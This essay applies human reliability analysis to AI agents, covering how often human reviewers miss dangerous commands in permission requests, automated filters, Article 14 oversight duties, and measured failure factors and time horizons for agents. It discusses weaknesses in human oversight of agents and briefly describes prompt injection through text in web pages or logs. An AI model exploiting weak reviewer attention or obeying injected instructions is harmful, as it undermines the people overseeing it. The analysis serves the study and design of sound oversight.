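The time rating can make the HEP far too low here. Nothing forces the programmer to answer quickly, so an analyst could rate the available time as expansive, with a multiplier of 0.01, and reduce the HEP from 0.2 to 0.002. But a reviewer who clicks after two seconds doesn't benefit from the extra time.

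If an agent makes 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it makes a harmful request about every 50 days. A reviewer with an HEP of 0.002 would approve one of these about every 68 years, while a reviewer with an HEP of 0.2 would approve one about every eight months.

### Why people miss rare targets

Most of the evidence on rarity comes from visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in 10 did, and 30 percent when one in 100 did.

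The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport screeners also miss rare targets.

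One might think that bored people simply stop being able to see the target. Most studies point to another explanation, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which is that people demand more evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory separates the two. It measures how well people can tell targets from everything else by

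*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. In Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ten people missed 10 percent of targets and raised false alarms on 0.70 percent of other trials when half the images contained a target. When 2 percent did, they missed 31 percent and raised false alarms on 0.06 percent. These averages give a *d*′ of 3.74 in the first case and 3.73 in the second. The ability to tell targets apart hardly changed, but people became much more reluctant to say "yes".

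That reluctance makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. In 1,000 images with 20 targets, it produces about 6.2 misses and 0.6 false alarms, or 6.8 mistakes. Behaving as if half the images contained targets would produce 2 misses and 6.9 false alarms, or 8.9 mistakes. But an agent's user loses only a minute by rejecting a good command, while approving a bad one might delete a database, so the user should accept far more false alarms. Users develop the habit anyway, probably because false alarms are the mistakes they notice.

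Inattention and feedback may also contribute to the misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) links them to wandering attention in an experiment with 60 people. Caruso and colleagues describe a driving-hazard experiment in which rarity increased misses only when participants learned after each trial whether they were right. An agent's user gets similar feedback whenever an approved command works.

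### Automation bias in medicine and aviation

An agent's request to take an action is an implicit recommendation, which people doing visual search don't get. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews experiments on how machine recommendations affect experts. In a randomized study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with the help of AI predictions. Accurate predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased ones lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy fell 9.1 points from the baseline, which wasn't a significantly smaller drop statistically.

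In another experiment, medical residents' accuracy at reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, fell from 57 to 48 percent when researchers made the computer's interpretation wrong. In cockpit simulations, some pilots also shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they wouldn't.

These drops in accuracy suggest that expertise offers limited protection, though they aren't HEPs for approving commands. Stein writes that experts are generally less vulnerable than novices but not immune, and that in one experiment teams did no better than individuals at noticing what the automation had missed.

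### An experiment with 1,053 reviewers

The most direct evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company was replacing most permission requests in its coding agent with an automated check. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

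The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time, so the miss probability was 0.86. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests.

The SPAR-H estimate of 0.2 was therefore far too low, even though the danger in the experiment was plain from the text, which favored the method. An analyst who rated every PSF as nominal would have predicted about 0.011. The multipliers would need a product of about 630 for SPAR-H's correction formula to give 0.86.

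People might be more careful with their own code than testers were with someone else's, so 0.86 could be too high for ordinary use. The decline during sessions is also uncertain, because the people who answered more than 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start. But a miss probability of 0.01 would be believable only if these problems accounted for the very large gap between 0.01 and 0.86.

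Anthropic's figures from real use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, which could be consistent with careful review. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than permission requests, or they may just disagree with plans more often.

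Some users avoid the review altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. If harmful requests are equally common in those sessions, the probability that one gets through is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40,

even with the SPAR-H estimate for the sessions that have a reviewer. A PRA analyst would include switching off the review as a separate HFE, much as they would include a maintenance crew leaving a backup pump out of service.

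### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

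These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as elevators. An ordinary coding agent isn't automatically high-risk, so many of the reviewers described here may fall outside the article even after those dates.

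Article 14 sets no maximum miss probability. A provider could supply a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and the reviewers might still miss most harmful actions. A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if reviewers catch only one dangerous command in seven. That reading would make the article a meaningful constraint, but someone would have to measure the miss probability. Stein cites a review that found automation bias even among users who knew that the system was imperfect, so awareness alone is a weak remedy.

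### Designing oversight that works

The case for human oversight is that most of these reviewers had a badly designed job. The NTSB made a similar argument about cockpits when it recommended displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. For AI agents, the obvious improvement is to ask less often. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and an automatic filter approves 99 percent of the safe requests but sends 90 percent of the harmful ones to a person. The person now sees about 1 percent of the requests, and one in 112 is harmful. If they miss 30 percent of those, as people did in visual search at a similar rarity, the filter and the person together miss

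0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

of the harmful requests. That is much better than 0.86, although even a perfect reviewer couldn't recover the 10 percent that the filter lets through.

A system could also let reviewers reverse their decisions. Fleck and Mitroff let another ten people correct their previous answer, and at 2 percent prevalence this reduced their misses from 27 to 10 percent. Many of them had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. An agent could hold an approved deletion for a minute so the user can cancel it. This would help with slips, but not if the user never understood what the command would do.

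Airports insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* that planted targets also help people find real ones. Their experiment tested 102 students using letters instead of luggage. It mainly helped them find the kind of target planted most often, so planting dangerous deletions might do little to help a reviewer notice a data leak. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in an earlier study, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

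### Capping the credit

The opposing case is that a risk model should limit the credit for human review, however good the design looks. Process-safety analysts commonly assume that an operator responding to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of ten at most. Anthropic's testers reduced it by a factor of only 1/0.86, or about 1.2, so a limit of ten would be far too high for routine permission requests.

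Like the floor on joint HEPs, a fixed cap gives a careful design and a careless one the same number. A company would have little reason to improve its review process if the improvement did not change the risk estimate.

It would be better to start with almost no credit and let the company earn more through tests. If reviewers catch all of 29 planted harmful actions without knowing which ones were planted, that shows with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, they would have to catch all of 299. The trials would have to be independent and come from many reviewers during normal work. The result would hold only for similar kinds of harm. It might also hold only while the company kept planting harmful actions, since Becker and colleagues attribute the benefit to people's belief that targets are common.

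The credit determines how good the other safeguards have to be, such as backups and limits on what the agent can reach. Suppose the company will accept one harmful outcome in ten years from the agent that makes a harmful request every 50 days. If its reviewers have a credit of ten, the other safeguards can let through one in seven of the harmful actions that the reviewers approve, but only one in 63 if the reviewers perform like Anthropic's testers.

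## A language-model agent: conditions that change its failure rate

The coding agent in the review examples made one harmful request in 10,000, whatever it was working on. A real agent's failure rate changes with its instructions, its tools and the length of the conversation, much as a crew's changes with its procedures and instruments. An analyst could treat the agent like an operator and adjust a nominal failure rate with PSFs. Some human PSFs don't apply to an agent, though, and the analyst would need to add others specific to agents.

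### SPAR-H's eight factors

| SPAR-H factor | Nearest condition for an agent | How a tester could vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Compute budget | Limit the minutes, the steps or the length of the reasoning |
| Stress | None | |
| Complexity | Complexity of the task | Add steps, tools or sources |
| Experience and training | Familiarity of the task in training | Compare common tasks with newly invented ones |
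| Procedures | The prompt | Remove, scatter or contradict instructions |
| Ergonomics and interface | Tool interface | Rename fields or change formats |
| Fitness for duty | Faults in the serving system, the computers that run the model | Delay, cut off or lose responses |
| Work processes | Software and people around the agent | Add or remove retries, checks and handovers |

An agent that runs out of compute budget is certain to fail, like a crew with inadequate time. Once the budget is sufficient, extra compute lowers the failure rate less dependably than extra time does in SPAR-H. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable. But Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*,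 found that two reasoning models did about as badly as the others when instructions arrived in pieces. The reasoning models' answers were 33 percent longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more unfounded assumptions.

Complexity has an obvious counterpart, but the analyst can't rate it by how hard the task looks. GAIA, one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, consists of research questions that are difficult for AI systems, though people usually answer more than 90 percent of them correctly. Experience is even harder to rate, because developers of commercial models seldom publish their training data.

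Rabanser and colleagues varied the tool interface by renaming fields, changing date formats and rearranging the data that tools returned. Most models handled these changes well, but a mismatch between model and interface can still be serious. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents in dialogue, GPT-OSS left the task open in 56.1 percent of dialogues because it gave its answer as plain text instead of calling the tool that marks a task as finished.

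Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20 percent of tool calls, and again most models scored close to the maximum. The test may have been easier than it sounds. According to the published outline of the software, it retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, before the agent sees an error. The agent would then see a fault in only

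0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

of its calls, or about 2 percent. These are also faults in the tools. A fault in the serving system, such as a response that stops halfway, would be closer to an operator who is unfit for duty.

Fatigue has no counterpart in a language-model agent. A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, so if the software clears the conversation between tasks, the thousandth task starts like the first. An agent may get worse during a long conversation, which looks like fatigue, but starting a new conversation removes the problem immediately. Stress has no clear counterpart either. Urgent language in a prompt might change what an agent does, but a tester can treat that as an effect of wording.

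### Wording, length and injected text

People misread ambiguous instructions, but missing capital letters don't usually make a competent operator do worse. To test whether such changes affect agents, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users. On τ-bench, a simulated airline service desk, the rewording had little effect on the performance of most leading models. On GAIA, several did much worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because a service desk allows few valid actions, whereas an agent that misreads a research question in GAIA can start a different search.

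Some rewordings also change the difficulty. One sample question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent by dividing its success rate under the changed condition by its normal success rate, with a maximum score of 1. A risk analyst needs the ratio of failure rates instead. If an agent's success rate falls from 99 to 97 percent, its score is 0.98, close to the maximum, but its failure rate has tripled from 1 to 3 percent.

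A factor shouldn't be based on the worst wording a tester can find, either. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites an earlier study in which changes of format alone moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and argues that the tester also has to know how often users write in each way. Suppose an agent fails 4 percent of the time with the wording that 90 percent of users choose, and 30 percent of the time with the rest. The average failure rate is 6.6 percent. Relative to the common wording, the factor for ordinary variation is therefore about 1.7, while the factor for the bad wording is 7.5.

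The mix of tasks in the operational profile also affects the failure rate. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one reading test and 55.2 percent on another.

Context length is the amount of text the model has to take into account, including the conversation so far. Its effect is difficult to isolate because a longer text usually contains more work. One of Laban and Hayashi's six tasks was to summarize about twenty documents, with inputs of tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). None of the 15 models scored above 32 out of 100, even with complete instructions. But the task had no short version for comparison, so the scores don't give a factor for length.

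Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*. They gave eight models 414 tasks in conversation, with and without two extra user messages that asked for clarification but didn't change the task. The extra messages raised the average failure rate from 44.6 to 49.0 percent, a factor of only 1.1, but the effect varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 12 to 42 percent on programming tasks and fell from 58 to 54 percent on database tasks.

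In *ToolTurns*, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7 percent of opening requests and 68.6 percent of second follow-up requests. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the follow-up requests were different tasks. The AI judge that scored them also had no access to the evidence from earlier requests, so it may have marked some correct answers as unsupported.

Injected text is text in a web page, email or log that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. If it gets there by accident, testers can plant similar sentences and measure the factor by which they change the failure rate. An attacker who writes such text is acting deliberately, as the Germanwings co-pilot did, and a factor measured in one test is little help in predicting the next attack. Rabanser and colleagues leave attacks out of their measurements, and Zhao says they need a separate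 security argument.

### Repeated runs and changed conditions

An agent can succeed and then fail at the same task under the same conditions, so a tester has to separate this variation from the effect of a condition. Laban and Hayashi's experiment was large enough to separate the two. They split each of 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per message. They gave each of 15 models every instruction ten times in its original form and ten times in pieces.

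Splitting the instructions across several messages reduced the models' performance by 39 percent on average. When the models got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95 percent of their original performance, so the splitting had lost little information. The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their first answer after the real details arrived. Two messages were enough to cause the problem. Repeating all the earlier pieces in every message recovered only 15 to 20 percent of the loss.

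The loss came mostly from inconsistency. A model's performance in its best runs, at the 90th percentile, fell by 16 percent. The gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. Laban and Hayashi also tested models at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimizes randomness in word choice. For two OpenAI models, this cut the gap to between 3 and 7 points when the instructions were complete, but it was still around 30 when they came in pieces. Even at zero temperature, small numerical differences on a busy server can change an answer, and in a conversation one changed answer affects everything after it.

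Whether failures vary by run or by task determines how much a second attempt helps. Suppose an agent fails in 20 percent of runs. If every task has a 20 percent chance of failure each time, two attempts both fail 4 percent of the time. If one task in five always fails, two attempts both fail 20 percent of the time. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by running each task five times and calculating

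consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the task's success rate. In the long run, the first agent would score 0.36 and the second would score 1, although their average failure rates are the same. Consistency was low across all the models they tested, and recent models were only slightly better.

Chance can also look like the effect of a condition. Suppose a tester tries five wordings 100 times each, and the agent's true failure rate is 4 percent with all of them. The chance that at least one wording produces seven or more failures is still 43 percent. A tester who reported only the worst wording would then wrongly conclude that it almost doubles the failure rate.

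### Estimating factors with a factorial test

In a factorial test, the tester runs the agent under every combination of the conditions, including all of them together. Take an invented agent that updates customer records and fails 4 percent of the time under good conditions. Splitting its instructions over several messages raises this to 12 percent, a factor of 3. An unfamiliar tool interface raises it to 16 percent, a factor of 4. If the factors multiply, as in SPAR-H, the failure rate with both should be

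0.04 × 3 × 4 = 0.48.

If they add, as in IDHEAS-ECA, it should be 0.04 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.24. The tester can find out by running both together and fitting the model

ln *p* = *a* + *bx*₁ + *cx*₂ + *dx*₁*x*₂,

where *p* is the failure probability and each *x* is 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it isn't. The two factors are e^*b* and e^*c*. The interaction factor, e^*d*, is the measured joint rate divided by the rate that multiplication predicts. If it is 1, multiplication works.

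With 500 independent runs for each of the four combinations, three possible results would be:

| Measured joint rate | Interaction factor | 95 percent interval | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 percent | 0.5 | 0.29 to 0.87 | Refuted: the true rate is lower |
| 48 percent | 1.0 | 0.58 to 1.7 | Consistent |
| 90 percent | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 | Refuted: the true rate is higher |

Even a measured rate of exactly 48 percent would only loosely confirm multiplication. Most of the uncertainty comes from the good conditions, where 500 runs produce just 20 failures. Increasing those runs to 3,000 would narrow the middle interval to between 0.69 and 1.4. The runs should also cover many tasks, the same ones in all four combinations.

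Eight conditions with two settings each give 256 combinations. Testing a well-chosen 64 of them is enough to estimate every condition's effect and every interaction between two conditions, provided that interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. At 500 runs per combination and ten cents per run, the test would cost $3,200. Rabanser and colleagues varied one condition at a time, which is cheaper but can't reveal interactions.

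Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, ran a small factorial test with 20 tasks, three levels of rewording, two levels of tool faults, two agent designs and two runs of each combination. With the older model Gemini 2.0 Flash, failures rose from 5 in 160 runs with the original wording to 19 in 160 with the heaviest rewording, a factor of 3.8. One of the designs, Reflexion, has the agent review its own failures, and the other, ReAct, is simpler:

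| Design | Failures with original wording | Failures with heaviest rewording | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 2 in 80 | 8 in 80 | 4.0 |
| Reflexion | 3 in 80 | 11 in 80 | 3.7 |

Gupta concludes that the gap between the designs widens under stress, and in percentage points it does, from about 1 to 4. But rewording multiplies the failures of both designs by about the same amount, so a model that multiplies factors would show no interaction. Some cells have only two or three failures, which is too few to tell which description is better.

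Chen and colleagues' data are a much stronger test. In some versions of their tasks, the user proposes a change and then rejects it, so the correct answer stays the same. The average failure rate across the eight models was 8.3 percent when everything came in one message, 15.8 percent when that message included a rejected change, and 44.6 percent when the task was spread over several messages without one. The factors are therefore 1.9 and 5.4. These are the predictions for both conditions together:

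| Rule for combining the effects | Predicted failure rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the failure rates | 85 percent |
| Multiply the odds of failure | 63 percent |
| Add the increases | 52 percent |
| Multiply the success rates | 49 percent |
| Measured | 53 percent |

Adding comes closest, and multiplying the failure rates is far off. This supports the rule in IDHEAS-ECA, at least for these two conditions. Interactions could still cancel out in the average. For the small model Qwen3-8B, adding predicts a failure rate of 61 percent on programming tasks, where the measured rate was 74 percent, and 97 percent on database tasks, where it was 82 percent. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each figure comes from only about 100 tasks, apparently run once each.

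### Whether a factor survives the next version

Some of SPAR-H's multipliers are based on judgment, but for an AI agent, a few thousand dollars is enough to measure a multiplier and test whether the factors' effects multiply.

The objection is that the value applies only to one version of one model. A crew's response to a misleading instrument probably changes little in ten years, but a developer can replace a model in months. Developers can also deliberately train a model to overcome a weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to answer instructions that arrive in pieces as well as they answer complete ones. On mathematics tasks, the training closed between 75 and 100 percent of the performance gap. A large factor measured before that training would be almost useless afterwards.

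Two of the experiments give some idea of how much factors change in practice, because Chen, Chen and colleagues adapted their tasks from Laban and Hayashi's. The percentages are failure rates with complete instructions and with instructions in pieces:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | Factor | GPT-5.6 Luna | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3.4 to 27.4 | 8.1 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Database queries | 7.0 to 54.0 | 7.7 | 5.6 to 57.0 | 10 |
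| Tool calls | 5.3 to 37.1 | 7.0 | 13.5 to 58.7 | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.3 to 29.3 | 3.5 | 4.9 to 23.3 | 4.8 |

The experiments differ in ways that affect the factors. Laban and Hayashi ended a conversation as soon as the model gave a correct answer, while the later experiment scored only the final answer. Still, the large difference in programming suggests that a factor from an older model can be far too high for a newer one, and the other three rows suggest that a weakness can also last. In mathematics, the newer model fails less often under both conditions but has the larger factor, because its failure rate fell more with complete instructions than with instructions in pieces.

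Factors don't transfer well from one developer's model to another's either. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, GPT-5.5 was best at remembering a user's constraints, which was Grok 4.5's weakest area. Grok remembered that a user had a cat and treated lilies as poisonous to cats, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered constraints well but sometimes reported a price the user had since changed.

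A factor can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Zhao's definition of the version under test includes the prompt, document retrieval, filters and request routing, and a provider may change some of these without telling its customers. An analyst should therefore record the whole configuration with each factor and repeat the test when any part of it changes.

The objection is a good reason not to publish a permanent table of AI multipliers like SPAR-H's, but a weaker reason not to measure them, because checking an old factor takes far fewer runs than estimating a new one. An analyst who applied GPT-4.1's programming factor to GPT-5.6 Luna would predict a failure rate of about 32 percent when instructions arrive in pieces, or 16 failures in 50 runs. At the measured rate of 7 percent, 50 runs would produce three or four failures.

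## One AI component modeled as a person, as hardware and as software

Suppose a nuclear plant uses an AI agent to write isolation plans, which list the valves to close and the breakers to open before a maintenance crew starts work. In tests, the agent gets a quarter of the plans wrong. The probability that two copies of the agent would both get the same plan wrong also depends on how their failures are related. If the copies fail independently, like two unrelated pumps, the probability is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 percent. If every failure comes from a fault that the copies share, it is 25 percent. If the copies are more like two engineers with the same training, THERP's high dependence level gives 0.25 × 0.625, or about 16 percent.

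### A constant failure rate

Engineers often assume that a pump fails at a constant rate per hour of running. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to agents. His reasoning was that a task is a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and a longer task has more of them. He measured a task's length by the time a person needs for it, not by how long the agent runs. If *h* is the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its probability of success on a task of length *t* is

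*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is then *h* × log₂(1.25), or 0.32*h*. METR calls these lengths the 50% and 80% time horizons.

This model needs very little data because one failure rate determines the whole curve. An agent that fails on a quarter of two-hour plans has a half-life of 289 minutes, so it should fail on 7 percent of half-hour plans and 44 percent of four-hour plans.

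By coincidence, METR (2026) also estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's original set of 170 tasks. A constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For 27-minute tasks, a constant rate implies that 6% of attempts fail, while METR's fitted curve gives 20%.

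Newer figures show a similar gap. On METR's larger set of 228 tasks, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes. In a comment on Moss (2026), *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a METR researcher gave an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, apparently for the same model. In a March note on its modeling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

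| Agent and task set | 50% horizon (minutes) | 80% horizon at a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original set | 56 | 18 | About 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original set | 289 | 93 | 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set | 320 | 103 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger set | 719 | 231 | About 70 |

The constant rate nearly fits the oldest of these models, but its predictions for the newer ones are two to four times too long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the horizons, already reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate makes them about three times shorter.

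METR's curve-fitting accounts for part of the gap. Agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR replaced the results for Opus 4.6 on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from 0.10 to at least 0.22. But the failures on easy tasks were real, and the half-life model can't explain them. An agent with a half-life of 289 minutes should fail a one-minute task only about once in 400 attempts.

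Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. He was persuaded by Hamilton (2026), who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard generalization with one more parameter:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*).

The failure rate is constant when *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on when *k* is lower, and rises when *k* is higher. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27.

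The choice of curve matters much more at the reliability a plant would want. With a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 99% horizon is about 4 minutes if the failure rate is constant and about 15 seconds on the Weibull curve. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. An analyst therefore can't rely on extending any of these curves to find the task length at which the failure probability is 0.01.

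### Whether differences between tasks explain the gap

A falling curve like this doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose 40 percent of tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other 60 percent are easy, with a half-life of 1,100 minutes. On 27-minute tasks the agent succeeds with probability

0.4 × 2^(−27/30) + 0.6 × 2^(−27/1100) ≈ 0.80,

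and on 289-minute tasks it succeeds 50 percent of the time. These invented half-lives reproduce both of METR's original figures for Opus 4.5, although each task has a constant failure rate. The average rate falls with length because the agent has already failed almost all the hard tasks, and the successes that remain are on easy ones.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant rates can exactly produce METR's type of curve whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Rates that fall during each task can also produce it exactly, and so can rates that rise. Ord mentioned the possibility of such mixtures in a footnote to his 2025 paper, but in his later essay he treats the low values of *k* as evidence that the rate falls.

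Repeated runs of the same task give more information. With a constant rate, two runs of a task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a task twice as long. In the example, two runs of a 289-minute task both succeed 42 percent of the time. If all tasks of that length were equally hard, both runs would succeed only 25 percent of the time.

Repeated runs of an AI model on the same task often all succeed or all fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, on tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long (close to its 50% horizon), always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR now plans six runs per task. If each run independently had a 50 percent chance of success, all six would agree on only 3 percent of tasks. Across METR's larger data set, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity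 of AI time horizons*, found that 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous. They would have expected about 60 percent if task length alone determined the chance of success.

So differences between tasks are large enough to matter, and they could account for the entire gap. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the rate falls within each task. For five leading models on the original tasks, the results suggest that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. On the larger set, that evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that METR had timed people doing. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Testers would have to run the same task at several lengths to distinguish between these explanations. Zhao's conclusions rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and AI assistants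 did much of the derivation, although Zhao reports checking the proofs personally.

Human time may also be the wrong unit for a failure rate. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A constant failure rate per minute of human time would instead mean that a capable agent fails a 30-minute task about ten times as often as a 3-minute one. The timings are also uncertain, since METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

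The size of the gap is disputed. METR put the 80% horizon at 42 minutes. The METR researcher read Moss's chart as showing around 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty and 5 minutes for a task picked at random. Two METR analysts replied that METR's method is already closer to measuring the horizon for a random task. One of them had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice METR's.

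### Mean time between failures

Reliability engineers often describe repairable equipment by its mean time between failures (MTBF). *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using MTBF for AI, along with human reliability analysis and methods for recovering from failures. It applies this framework to status data from platforms such as OpenAI's.

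MTBF suits a service outage well. An outage has a start and an end, its timing is measured in real time, and computers break down at fairly steady rates. If the isolation agent takes half an hour to write a plan and the service fails on average once in 200 hours, an outage would interrupt 0.25 percent of plans. The agent gets 25 percent of plans wrong while the service is working normally, so this MTBF would cover only about one in a hundred of the agent's failures.

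An MTBF for wrong plans is harder to define, because an idle agent writes no plans and a busy one may write a wrong plan that nobody notices for months. Counting wrong plans per plan written makes more sense than counting them per hour, but the rate then depends on which plans the plant needs. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability of AI depends more on its environment than the reliability of traditional software does, and that some errors may be impossible to remove.

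### Fixed faults and varying inputs

In the software model, the faults are fixed and the randomness comes from the inputs, so the failure rate is the share of the operational profile that triggers a fault. To use this model, an analyst has to divide the inputs into kinds, estimate how often each kind occurs, and test the component on each.

The two-thirds of tasks that GPT-5 always passed or always failed fit this description well. The agent's results also shift with the selection of tasks, as we would expect if it behaves like software. When METR moved to its larger set and a new testing system, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and to chance. Leaving out the 34 tasks with published solutions cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, mostly because the model had done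 very well on a few optimization problems.

The software model can't account for the other third of tasks, where GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same input. It is also less useful for making repairs than it is with an ordinary program. A programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and check which other functions use it. A developer who retrains an AI model to fix its reading of valve diagrams may change its behavior on any other task.

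### How much testing can show

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, set out how little testing can prove about very reliable software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for *t* hours without failing, its inputs have matched the operational profile, and there is no other strong evidence about its failure rate. If all failure rates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is

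*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After a year without failures, the chance of another such year is only one half. To be 99 percent sure of a year without failures, the testers would need to have already seen 99 such years. The yardstick for catastrophic aircraft failures is a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that none of the available supporting evidence, whether experience with similar programs, good development practice, redundant versions or mathematical proof, could justify confidence in the most demanding reliability figures. They advised against designs that need software to meet such figures.

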